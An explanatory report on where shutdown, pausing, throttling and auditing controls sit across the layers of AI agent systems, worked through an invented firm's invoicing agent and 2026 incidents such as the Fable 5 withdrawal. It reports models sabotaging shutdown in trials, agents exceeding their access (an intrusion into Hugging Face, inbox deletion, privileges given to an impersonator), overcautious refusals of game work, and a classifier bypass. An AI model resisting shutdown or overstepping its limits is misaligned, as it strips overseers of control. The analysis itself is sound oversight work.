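# Where shutdown and control duties belong in layered AI agent software

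## The layers of an AI agent and what it means to stop one

An AI agent is a model, usually a large language model, running inside software that lets it take actions in a repeated loop with limited human involvement. An agent can send an email, for example, where a chatbot would only draft it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes these systems as already widely used to produce software, conduct business and automate personal errands.

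Few AI agents come entirely from one company. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five other cybersecurity agencies, lists an agent's parts: the model, external tools, external data sources, memory, planning workflows, and the privileges that let the system act. Each part often comes from a different party. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented thirty prominent agents at the end of 2025 and found that nearly all relied on three model families, GPT, Claude and Gemini, regardless of who built the product. At one extreme, OpenAI controls ChatGPT Agent's model, the software around it and the virtual computer it works on; at the other, a customer assembles the agent from parts. Lawmakers who want a way to halt agents tend to speak of a switch, as in the AI Kill Switch Act that two members of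 the US House proposed in July 2026, but it is not obvious where the switch would go in an assembled agent.

### An invented firm and its agent

A hypothetical ten-person firm has handed its invoicing and some software chores to an agent. The firm downloaded an open-source scaffold, the software that runs the loop, keeps memory and carries out the actions the model requests. It installed the scaffold on a virtual machine rented from a cloud company. The scaffold calls a commercial model through a gateway, software that routes, logs and limits requests to models. If the first model provider stops responding, the gateway automatically switches to a second, which is called failover.

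The agent holds three access tokens (strings of characters that work as temporary keys) for the firm's email, code repository and payments account. Each token expires an hour after issue. The agent takes 20 actions a minute, and each action needs one model call. This morning it began sending wrong invoices. Another 200 are already queued on the rented machine, where a routine in the scaffold will send them with no further model calls. At 20 a minute, the queue will be empty in ten minutes.

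### How the loop works

Before the loop starts, someone has to tell the model which tools exist. A tool is a function that the scaffold lets the model call, such as sending an email or running a command, and its description gives a name and the inputs it takes. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the documentation that the maker of the Claude models publishes for software developers, then sets out the cycle:

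1. The scaffold sends the model API, the interface to the provider's model, a request containing the task and the list of tools.
2. The model returns a structured block that names a tool and fills in its inputs, for instance an email address and the text of an invoice.
3. The scaffold reads the block and runs the function. If the function acts on an outside account, the scaffold presents the credential for that account.
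4. The scaffold sends a new request with the earlier messages, the model's response and the result of the action.
5. The cycle repeats until the model returns something other than a tool request, such as a finished answer or a refusal.

Anthropic's documentation states that "the model never runs anything on its own." AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes the same division of work for the models it hosts. At both companies, however, some tools run on the provider's own servers. Anthropic's include web search and code execution, and one request may set off several searches before a reply comes back. For those tools, the provider both produces the request for an action and carries it out. The invented firm's emails and payments do not work this way.

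In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, Perez (2026) argues that a model asked to send an email only outputs a request. Whether the email is sent depends on the program that controls the email account. That program is conventional software, so conventional measures such as revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection will halt it, whatever text the model produces.

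Telling an agent to stop is unreliable. Perez cites more than 100,000 trials by Schlatter and colleagues on thirteen models, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Moving the instruction into the system prompt, the standing text that outranks a user's message, made most of the models more likely to resist. Perez grants that these set-ups were contrived, and in a benchmark of ordinary, harmless situations resistance to shutdown was among the rarer faults, at about 16%. But in an ordinary office, too, an instruction to stop is only text. If the firm's owner types "stop invoicing", those words are added to the next request to the model, but the 200 queued invoices never pass through the model.

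### Who controls each layer

The firm is the operator, the party that installs and runs the agent (the nearest term in EU law is "deployer"). Several other parties are also involved.

| Layer | In the invented firm | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and model API | A commercial model, with a second as backup | Two model providers, each for its own servers |
| Gateway | Routes model requests and handles failover | Whoever runs it: the operator, or a company that sells it as a service |
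| Scaffold | The open-source program that runs the loop | The operator runs it; the maintainers publish and update the code but do not run the firm's copy |
| Credentials | Three one-hour tokens | The operator grants the access; the issuing service can withdraw it |
| Receiving services | Email, code repository, payments | The companies that run those services |
| Host | A rented virtual machine | The operator administers it; the cloud company controls the hardware beneath |

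Perez divides the layers differently, into six places where an agent can be stopped: the model, the interfaces to tools and services, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the processors, and the electricity supply. Unlike the table, this list includes processors and electricity, but it omits a gateway between scaffold and model. Perez assigns the interfaces to the deployer, although a payments company can also block an agent from using its service.

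Perez concludes that the developer, deployer and infrastructure operator can each stop only part of an agentic system. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a document with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, likewise find that "no single actor controls the full stack." This is somewhat too strong for a set-up as small as the invented firm's. The firm can kill the scaffold, withdraw the tokens and switch off the machine, which together end nearly everything except what the agent has already sent outside the firm. But if the operator is asleep, has not noticed, does not know how to stop the agent or does not want to, someone else must act, and everyone else controls only part of the system. Gardhouse and colleagues call the legal side of this the many-hands problem, in which responsibility is split among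 model providers, system providers and deployers, and duties to disclose information do not repair the split.

Even an attentive operator may lack a good way to stop an agent. Of the 30 agents in the index by Staufer and colleagues, 20 had documented ways to pause or stop them, while four ran autonomously and had none documented. The index was compiled from public documents without testing the agents, so undocumented controls may still exist, though they are of limited use to someone who needs to stop an agent.

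### Pausing, throttling, auditing, shutting down

Pausing an agent means halting it so that it can later resume from where it stopped. This requires a saved state, which the loop partly provides because each new request includes the conversation so far. For example, when Anthropic's loop for server-run tools reaches its repetition limit, it returns a reply marked as a paused turn, and the application resumes by sending the conversation again. Queued work is harder to pause, because if the firm pauses the loop but forgets the sending routine, the invoices still go out on schedule. If the agent resumes two hours later, its tokens will also have expired, and some customers may have already paid.

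Throttling limits how fast or how much an agent can act without halting it. If the invented agent were cut from 20 actions a minute to 2, its queue would take a hundred minutes to clear instead of ten, which would give someone time to open an invoice and read it. The limit has to apply to sending, because a cap on model calls would not affect the queue. Bengio and colleagues ask developers to build graduated interventions, from throttling and pausing to isolation and full termination. They point to an IBM framework whose "containment ladder" begins by slowing an agent's tool calls and ends, in critical cases, with a kill switch that permits no recovery.

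An audit reconstructs from records what an agent did, on whose instruction and with what effect, but it does not stop the agent. Without one, the firm cannot tell which of the morning's invoices were wrong. Establishing who gave the instructions is the hard part. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. Every action runs under the agent's trusted identity, so the logs look legitimate, and even a complete and accurate list of actions would mislead whoever read it.

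Permanent shutdown requires more than ending a process. Bengio and colleagues list what retiring an agent involves: exporting or deleting its data, revoking credentials, ending sub-agents and background tasks, releasing cloud and network resources, and preserving the evidence for an audit. They leave the method to future research. The order of these steps matters, because a firm that gives up its rented machine before copying the logs loses the means of finding out what the agent did. Perez notes that cutting the power poses a similar risk, since it can corrupt the logs.

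### Four things "stop" can mean

Suppose the owner of the invented firm calls the model provider, and the provider blocks the account. The provider can truthfully report that it has stopped the agent, in the sense that its model will produce no new output. But the gateway then switches to the second provider, and the loop continues. If both providers refuse, the loop stalls, but the jobs already in the queue still run.

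Stopping an agent can also mean that it takes no further actions. This requires someone to halt the scaffold and its sending routine on the host. The invoices then stay where they are. However, the tokens remain valid for the rest of their hour, and any program with a copy can use them, including a scaffold that restarts by itself. At 20 actions a minute, a full hour allows 1,200 actions.

Stopping an agent can also mean revoking all its access. The email, repository and payments services then reject its tokens, so it cannot send invoices through the firm's accounts, wherever the scaffold is running. But the scaffold may keep calling the model and attempting actions that fail, while the firm pays for every call. Because an agent can lose its access and still produce output, achieving a stronger form of stopping does not guarantee the weaker ones.

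The customers care whether the effects continue. Invoices already delivered remain in their inboxes, and some customers will pay them. Perez calls such effects the blind spot of stopping, because no interruption at any site undoes a message sent, a payment placed or a record changed. Bengio and colleagues, however, count reversal as part of interruptibility and make whoever controls the execution environment responsible for it. They cite a Google Cloud proposal for "undo stacks", which bundle an agent's actions so that an operator can reverse them as a unit. This can work for a database entry or a code change, but not for an email that a customer has read, where the only remedy is a further action such as a correction, a refund or an apology.

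A stop is partial if it takes effect at one layer while activity continues at another. Most of the stops that any one party can apply to the invented agent are partial, so it helps to know exactly what each one leaves running.

### Five questions for every layer

Perez asks what any means of interruption can stop, where and how quickly, who can use it, and what collateral harm it causes. Five questions are enough to assess a control at any layer of an agent: what it can reach, how precisely it works, how fast it works, what the party holding it can see, and how easily the activity can bypass it.

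Adjacent layers can stop very different parts of an agent's activity. The payments company can refuse the agent's payments but cannot stop its email. A model provider can stop any task that needs new model output, but not anything already in the queue.

A precise control stops the invoice work without interrupting the code repository work, while switching off the host stops both, along with anything else the firm runs on that machine. Staufer and colleagues found that some business platforms offer only a choice between stopping all agents and withdrawing the deployment. Providers can face the same problem on a far larger scale. In June 2026, a US order required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

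Whether a stop is fast enough depends on how quickly the agent works. A stop that takes ten minutes to arrange saves none of the 200 invoices, and waiting for a token to expire can take an hour.

A party knows there is something to stop only if it can see signs of it. The email company can notice a burst of messages even if it doesn't know the correct prices. Some parties must act on incomplete information. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and according to Perez, OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

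An agent can bypass a stop without scheming to do so. The firm installed failover to keep running through an outage, and a gateway can't easily distinguish a provider's refusal from an outage. Perez adds that a program cut off from one tool may retry, use another or take a different route, and that a program whose server goes down can start again elsewhere. People can also bypass the check on who may give the order. In one case Perez cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had merely changed a display name to match the owner's.

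## What the model provider can stop, slow down and see

The hypothetical firm's agent sends a request to a model provider's servers for each new decision, so the provider can intervene. It can decline one request, slow them all down, reject every request made with the firm's API key, close the account, or withdraw the model from the market. Broader controls stop more harmless work along with the harmful work.

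### Refusing one request

A provider trains its model to decline some tasks. It can also run classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and replies and block the ones that look harmful. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the classifiers that screen for help with cyberattacks in Claude Fable 5, a model the company released in June 2026. When they block a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user receives a notice. An agent's loop can continue after a block because the scaffold still gets a reply and goes on to the next step.

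Classifiers also block harmless work. Anthropic sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably benign, and it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Blunt rules cause similar trouble. In *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games*, Constantin (2026) reported complaints from developers that Anthropic's coding agent was turning down commissioned game work. At the invented firm, however, a classifier would fail to block a harmful error, because an invoice with a wrong price looks like any other invoice.

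OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers, describes a milder step. If OpenAI suspects a user of breaking its policies, it may hold back a reply while it runs more checks, and cancel it if a check fails. OpenAI also issues safety alerts through its API, including one for "potentially unintended data access". Each alert has a "request_paused" field. According to OpenAI's documentation, the field records whether OpenAI registered a block on the request, but does not confirm that the response stopped running on OpenAI's servers.

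### Slowing every request

Providers limit how much each customer can use a model. Anthropic's documentation page *Rate limits* lists ceilings on requests per minute and on input and output tokens per minute (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Anthropic says the limits are meant to prevent abuse, avoid accidental overspending and share capacity fairly. In November 2026, the lowest standard tier allowed between 1,000 and 4,000 requests a minute, depending on the model. The invented agent makes 20 a minute, and a small firm's malfunctioning agent will rarely come near the limits.

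Somebody would have to set a lower limit deliberately. Suppose the agent's limit falls from 20 model calls a minute to 2. It then makes a decision every 30 seconds instead of every 3, but the 200 queued invoices still go out at full speed.

The owner may be able to set this limit without asking the provider. Anthropic applies its standard limits to a whole organisation but lets the customer set lower ones for a workspace, a subdivision of the account. A firm that gives the agent its own workspace can therefore slow it without slowing anything else. OpenAI also applies its limits to organisations and projects rather than to individual users. A firm that puts everything in one workspace or project can't use these limits to slow just one agent.

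Customers can also easily get around a request cap by accident. OpenAI advises those who run short of requests but have tokens to spare to pack several tasks into each request. A scaffold that put ten invoices into each request would be back to 20 decisions a minute on an allowance of 2 requests. A token cap is harder to get around this way. Because the scaffold resends the conversation at every step, an agent with 25,000 tokens of history uses 500,000 input tokens a minute at 20 requests, which is Anthropic's lowest standard ceiling for its Fable models. But Anthropic does not count repeated text that the API reads from a cache, so a long-running agent may use far less of its allowance than its volume of text suggests.

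Spending caps come closest to an automatic pause. At Anthropic's lowest standard tier, the cap is $500 a month, and customers who reach it cannot use the API until the first day of the next month unless they get a higher limit. Customers can also set a lower cap. However, a cap won't reliably stop an agent that is making mistakes, because writing 200 wrong invoices costs about as much as writing 200 correct ones.

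The scaffold also has to interpret the refusal correctly. OpenAI's official libraries automatically retry requests that exceed a temporary limit, so a throttled agent may just run more slowly without anyone noticing. At Anthropic, a request over the monthly tier cap returns the same error type as one sent a few seconds too soon. The two responses differ in a more detailed error code, and the one for the monthly cap has no header giving the waiting time. A scaffold that ignores both differences may keep retrying for weeks.

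### Revoking a key or closing an account

The firm's scaffold identifies itself to the model API with a key. If the firm or the provider revokes the key, every later request that uses it fails. Revocation takes effect quickly. It stops only the invoicing agent's model calls if each agent has its own key, but it stops everybody's if the whole office shares one. Revoking the key does not affect the three tokens for email, code and payments, which other companies issued.

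Many customers of model providers are businesses with their own users. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that these businesses send a safety identifier, a code for the individual end user, with each request. If OpenAI detects suspicious cybersecurity activity above its thresholds, according to its documentation, it may temporarily revoke that user's access to certain models. If the business has sent no identifiers, the whole organisation may lose access. When OpenAI is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the identifier entirely. According to its guide, it cannot currently unblock an identifier, so the block is a shutdown rather than a pause. The block only keeps the person out if the business doesn't give them a new identifier.

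A provider that closes a customer's account can cut off much more than the model. Google's *Abuse monitoring*, which covers its Gemini API, lists four steps: an email to the customer, temporary usage limits, temporary suspension, and permanent closure of access to Gemini "and other Google services." Google Cloud's terms also allow Google to suspend a customer's cloud services over flagged prompts. If the invented firm rented its machine from the company that supplied its model, that company could take away both with one decision.

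When a provider cuts off a user's access to a model, the user's other services can be affected too. In February 2026, Google cut off users of Antigravity, its coding platform, who had connected it to OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold for personal agents. OpenClaw was three months old and had more than 219,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub. VentureBeat's *Google clamps down on Antigravity malicious usage cutting off OpenClaw users* reports Google's complaint that these users were drawing so heavily on Gemini that other customers' service suffered. Some of the users who were cut off said they had lost their Google accounts. Digital Watch's *OpenClaw users face account suspensions under Google AI rules* mentions reports of disruption to Gmail and to Workspace, Google's office software.

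If an agent's email is also with Google, such a suspension stops the agent much more effectively than a refusal from the model, because the agent loses its email as well. The owner loses it too. In a thread on its developer forum, *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, Google later announced an automated "unban" of every affected account, though its terms still forbade the connection. Reversing all the suspensions suggests that Google either had no quick way to tell the heaviest users from the rest or decided that doing so was not worth the trouble.

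A customer who thinks a safety block is a mistake usually has to ask the provider to lift it. If OpenAI repeatedly blocks someone's legitimate requests, it tells them to send its support team the exact message, the time and the request's identifier. When an agent runs overnight, probably no one will be awake to do this.

### Restricting other people's scaffolds

A provider can also exclude a whole class of client software. The Next Web (2026) reported that on 4 April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their monthly plans to run OpenClaw and similar scaffolds. Subscribers could still pay separately, at up to 50 times their previous cost. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reported that in May Anthropic said it would bring outside scaffolds back on paid plans, with a separate monthly credit. Anthropic paused that change on 15 June. Its *Use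 the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* states that third-party apps will keep drawing from subscription limits for now.

The dispute was mostly about money. Axios notes that a person might send a model dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, while a coding agent can generate thousands of requests, and a flat monthly fee is priced for usage closer to the person's. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance*, its current rules for Claude Code, tells developers who build products on Claude to use API keys and forbids them to route requests through their users' subscription logins. Anthropic reserves the right to enforce this without prior notice. The same power could serve safety purposes. If a particular scaffold turned out to have a dangerous flaw, a provider that could recognise its traffic could refuse it everywhere at once.

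The weakness is that the provider can't reliably identify the client software. It knows which credential came with a request and may recognise other signs of the software, but a modified scaffold can send different signs. Almost any software can also use an ordinary API key. The invented firm pays with one, so neither the April change nor its reversal would have affected its agent.

### What reaches the provider's servers

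A provider has quite a lot of evidence for judging whether an agent has gone wrong. It receives the prompts and the reported results of earlier actions, and its model writes each request for a new action. In the firm's case, those requests include the recipient and text of each invoice. Providers can also search past traffic across all their customers for patterns of misuse, which no single operator can do.

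The provider, however, learns about the outside world through the scaffold. If the model calls a tool to send an email and the next request includes a success message, the provider knows only that the scaffold reported success. The email may have bounced or may still be in the queue. If the scaffold crashed after sending it, the provider receives no report. The provider sees the outcome directly only when the tool runs on its own servers.

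The provider may not know who is behind the request either. OpenAI's safety identifiers are optional, and OpenAI asks businesses to hash the username or email address, which turns it into a code that doesn't reveal the person. If an agent alternates between two providers' models through the firm's gateway, neither provider can see the requests sent to the other. Each sees only part of the conversation, or sees all of it but with some steps produced by a model it doesn't run.

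How long the provider can look back depends on the product and the contract. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 to investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards, and that this change did some harm to its relationships with customers. Google Cloud keeps prompts that it logs for abuse monitoring for up to 90 days. Some customers pay for, or negotiate, zero retention. OpenAI's safety alerts for these customers' requests omit the description of what went wrong, which gives them less help in finding the fault.

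### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The largest stop a model provider has yet carried out began with a report about a single weakness. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 went to the general public behind the classifiers described above, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

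Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and Jassy spoke to him the same day.

Officials spent much of the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern Time, cited a national security threat without giving further details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The models were still up when the deadline passed. At 5:21 p.m., a letter arrived from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department controls exports.

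The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before it gave anyone outside the United States, or any foreign national inside it, access to either model. Axios' *Scoop* adds that Anthropic faced penalties if it did not comply. The requirement covered people inside the country because of the idea of a "deemed export", under which giving a foreigner access to a controlled technology counts as exporting it, wherever the foreigner is. It also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees.

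The order took effect at once, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. They were offline by about 10 p.m., but Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

The breadth of this stop may have been intended. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) gives a US official's account of a call that night between Lutnick and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. According to the official, Amodei had realised that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick answered that this was the goal. If the account is right, a way to sort users by nationality might have changed the form of the order without satisfying the people who wrote it.

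The government argued that the bypass exposed hacking abilities beyond those of other models. An official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the country's national security systems were better protected. A person familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic's attitude, saying the order would never have come if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

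Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow, that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but under a law with a fair and transparent process. It warned that if every narrow bypass justified a recall, no leading developer could release a new model.

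Anthropic later tested the claim about other models and found that every model it tried, from its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could write the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, also read Amazon's report and thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it. Anthropic seems to have had the better argument about what the bypass added to an attacker's abilities, but that doesn't settle whether it should have paused access while it checked. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, denies that there was any real bypass but still thinks that the White House needs the power to take such a model offline and that Anthropic should have complied when first asked.

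Restoring the models took much longer than removing them. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington and trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in the report more than 99% of the time but raised more false alarms during ordinary coding. A US official told Axios that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, and the National Security Agency had judged earlier changes inadequate and asked for more. On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to return to a set of American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these were more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Perez points out that this staged return depended on evidence at each step, and that laws on stopping AI contain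 almost nothing on how a system may restart.

The withdrawal was fast for the number of people it affected. Less than five hours after the letter, a model that Anthropic had deployed to hundreds of millions of people was unavailable to all of them, and nobody had needed to find any customer's machine. Most of those hours probably went on calls and decisions, since the provider could take the technical step itself. A provider that can cut access in seconds is still slow if it first has to argue about whether to do so. In this case, an agent like the invented firm's, at 20 actions a minute, could have taken about 5,600 actions between the arrival of the letter and 10 p.m.

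The withdrawal was also far less precise than a request the government had made some weeks earlier. According to a source close to Anthropic quoted by Herrera and Nolan, officials asked the company to cut off one telecommunications firm's access to Mythos, and Anthropic quickly did. It could do so because it knew the customer by name. A provider can sort users only by the facts it holds about them, such as organisation, key or plan, and Anthropic had no reliable record of nationality. A law requiring providers to stop "all agents" of some kind would raise the same problem. Unless providers had already recorded which accounts ran such agents, they would have to guess or stop everyone.

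Withdrawing a model does not necessarily stop the agents that use it. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to check autonomous agents, model names and fallback settings for hidden uses of the two models. An agent set to fall back to Opus 4.8 could have kept working through Friday night on that slightly weaker model.

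### When a cloud company resells the model

Fable 5 returned on 1 July, first on Anthropic's own services. Customers who bought it through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to re-enable access there. When a model is sold through a cloud company, at least two parties can switch it off, and a customer may need both to restore access.

Who controls what depends on the contract, and AWS sells Claude in more than one way. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic manages the rate limits outside AWS's quota system, according to AWS's documentation. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS's general service for AI models, the customer signs in with an AWS credential and buys under an agreement with AWS. If the invented firm used Bedrock, AWS would be the natural party to suspend its account. Anthropic could withdraw the model, but might never learn that the firm existed.

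Anyone trying to stop an agent quickly needs to reach the company that holds the customer's account. Anthropic holds the accounts of its direct customers, but it may be unable to find the account of a customer who uses its models through Amazon Bedrock. In June, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to find out whether any vendor could keep routing requests to a suspended model unless the business itself stopped it. A legal duty to suspend an agent's model access would have to name both the model's developer and the party that holds the customer's account.

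### Beyond the provider's reach

Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was one of the models that reproduced the exploit demonstration in Anthropic's tests. Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and run it without the developer's servers. An order like the one of 12 June would not have affected copies that people had already downloaded. Those copies would keep working even if Moonshot stopped distributing the file or published a safer version.

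If the invented firm ran such a model on its own rented machine, it would take over nearly all the controls described in this section. It would have to set its own limits and keep its own logs, and it could switch off the classifiers or never install any. No outside company would normally see the prompts. If the firm instead paid a hosting company for access to Kimi, that company would be its model provider and could revoke its keys or suspend its account, but Moonshot still couldn't shut off the firm's access. The developer of an open-weight model has to build in any safeguards it wants before release, and users can later remove many of them by training the model further.

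A commercial provider also cannot halt software on somebody else's computer. Google's bans in February cut people off from Antigravity, and in some cases apparently from their email, but OpenClaw stayed installed on their machines and needed only a different model to start working again.

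## What open-source agent software can stop, and what its authors cannot

The scaffold runs both the model loop and the routine that sends the invented firm's queued invoices, so someone who controls the scaffold can halt both. Two open-source scaffolds, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, show what these controls look like in 2026. OpenClaw is the personal-agent software whose users lost access to Google's coding platform in February, and Hermes Agent comes from the AI company Nous Research. Both run on the operator's own machine and take instructions through chat apps such as Telegram. They can also start further agents, called sub-agents, and run jobs on a schedule.

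### Approval before an action

A scaffold can ask a person before it carries out an action. OpenClaw's *Permission modes* lists five settings for commands that an agent wants to run on the operator's machine:

- "deny": no commands run.
- "allowlist": only commands that the operator has listed in advance run.
- "ask": listed commands run, and a person decides on the rest.
- "auto": listed commands run, and a second model reviews the rest, passing doubtful ones to a person.
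- "full": everything runs without a prompt.

OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* lists the default as "full", or "deny" in a sandbox (an isolated environment). In April 2026 OpenClaw described running without prompts as "now the default host behavior", which suggests the maintainers had loosened an earlier setting.

Hermes is stricter by default. According to Nous Research's *Security*, it compares each command with a list of dangerous patterns, such as deleting a whole folder or dropping a database table. If a command matches, a second model approves it, refuses it or refers it to the user. Hermes refuses the command if the user doesn't answer within five minutes, or immediately in a scheduled job, where no user is present. The operator can turn the prompts off for a session by typing "/yolo". A few commands, such as wiping the disk, stay blocked whatever the settings.

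These checks are designed to protect the operator's computer. Hermes skips them when it runs commands inside a container, a sealed-off part of the machine, because commands there can't damage the rest of the machine. But a wrong invoice sent from inside a container still reaches the customer. Even if Hermes ran the checks, they wouldn't catch an email with a wrong price, because it matches no pattern for a dangerous command.

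OpenClaw's "ask" mode might catch the invoices, but it could prompt the owner for each one. Suppose the firm's agent sends each invoice with its own command. Answering a prompt with "always allow" covers only that exact command in the directory where the owner approved it. The next invoice has a different recipient, so it raises another prompt. After a few dozen of the 200, most people would either approve without reading or write a broad rule that lets all invoices through.

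### Limits on tools, steps and spending

An operator can also withhold a tool. In OpenClaw, a rule that denies a tool overrides any rule that allows it. But OpenClaw's *Policy as code* warns that these rules filter tools by name, not by effect. An agent without the file-writing tool can still write files if it is allowed to run shell commands. Similarly, the invented firm could remove its payments tool, but an agent that can run commands and read the payments token might still reach the account.

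Hermes lets a user set a standing goal that the agent pursues over many turns, each of which can include several actions. It stops after 20 turns by default, according to Nous Research's *Slash Commands Reference*. OpenClaw can detect when an agent is stuck in a loop and block a tool call after 20 repetitions without progress. In May 2026, OpenClaw's *Loop detection* listed this detector as off by default, apart from a narrow guard that acts just after the scaffold has condensed an overlong conversation. Even if the firm turned the detector on, it would probably miss the invoices, because each one has a new recipient and produces a new result.

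Docker's *Budget* describes limits on money, tokens and working time in the company's agent program. A run stops when it crosses any of them, but none applies unless the operator sets it. Anthropic likewise tells developers who use its agent toolkit that the agent loop has no limit unless they add one, and recommends a budget for agents in production. In Hermes, a spending limit the operator has set for an outside tool server still holds after "/yolo" turns off approval prompts.

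A budget has to cover sub-agents too. Docker makes them all draw on a single budget, because otherwise an agent could multiply its allowance by starting more of them. By default, an OpenClaw agent can have five active sub-agents, each of those can have five more, and so on down to a fifth level. That allows 3,905 sub-agents beneath one agent, though the machine would probably fail before reaching that number. With a separate allowance of 50 cents each, they could spend almost $2,000.

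### Stopping the process instead of asking the model

In February 2026, software blogger Willison (2026) reproduced a user's account of an OpenClaw agent that deleted the contents of an inbox, even though the user had told it to "confirm before acting". Messages from the user's phone failed to stop the agent, so the user ran to the Mac mini that hosted it.

"Confirm before acting" was an instruction to the model, which can lose track of instructions in a long conversation. An approval mode is a setting that the scaffold applies whatever the model does. Anthropic makes the same distinction for its coding agent, where permission rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model." Some models resist shutdown, but ending the process doesn't require the model's agreement.

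The difference is hard to see in chat, because users type commands to the scaffold and remarks to the model in the same box. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* lists 20 English phrases, among them "stop", "please stop" and "do not do that", that abort the current run when they are the whole message. By default, any other message, such as "stop sending those invoices", goes to the model as guidance for the work in progress. All Things How, a how-to site, explains that OpenClaw also drops commands from people who are not on its list of permitted senders, so the first employee to notice that the invoices are wrong may be unable to stop them.

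Some documented ways to stop work still go through the model. For commands an OpenClaw agent has left running in the background, the documented method is to ask the agent to kill them. An operator who doubts that the agent will comply can end them through the operating system. Hermes blocks the agent from stopping or restarting Hermes's own main process, even with the user's approval, because a restart from inside could set off a loop of restarts. Telling the agent to shut itself down therefore fails in Hermes even if the model tries to comply, and someone has to stop the program from outside.

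### What happens to work in progress

The stop commands differ in what they leave running. The table is based on the pages already cited, as well as OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* and Nous Research's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)*.

| Command | Work already under way | Scheduled jobs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, "/stop" in the chat | Ends the current run, clears its queue and cancels sub-agents; commands deliberately started in the background carry on | Separate controls |
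| Hermes, "/stop" in a chat app | Interrupts the agent and kills background processes | Separate controls |
| Hermes, "/pause" | Finishes normally | New runs wait until someone lifts the pause |
| Hermes, "hermes cron cancel" | Ends the current run of one scheduled job | The next run starts on time |
| Hermes, "hermes cron remove" | Ends the current run of one scheduled job | The job is gone |

What will stop the 200 invoices depends on how the firm built its sending routine. If the routine is a background command in OpenClaw, "/stop" halts the agent, but the invoices keep going out. If it is a scheduled script in Hermes, "/pause" doesn't stop them either, although Nous Research calls that command a "global emergency stop", because a script that has already started runs to the end. "Cancel" would work much better, because Hermes normally picks up the request in under a second and then ends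 the script and everything it started. At one invoice every three seconds, that would keep nearly all the remaining invoices from being sent. But a recurring job will start again at its next scheduled time unless the owner also pauses or removes it.

A stop can also fail in part. OpenClaw reports how many sub-agents "/stop" ended and how many it could not end, and treats an incomplete cancellation as an error. Without that report, an owner might see the chat go quiet and assume that everything had ended.

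Ending the main process is more forceful than typing "/stop", but the work may not stay stopped as long. OpenClaw saves the state of its sub-agents, and those interrupted by a restart resume once they have checked what happened to any action whose outcome is uncertain. Sub-agents that the operator explicitly stopped stay stopped. According to OpenClaw's *Manage automations*, the program also catches up by default on recurring jobs that it missed while it was off. Hermes catches up on held work when someone lifts a pause. An owner who shuts the machine down on Friday and restarts it on Monday may therefore set the invoicing off again. It is safer to stop the run and disable the scheduled jobs before ending the process.

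Before it resumes interrupted work, OpenClaw also checks that the operator who started the work still has authority. If the owner has changed the program's shared password in the meantime, the work does not resume.

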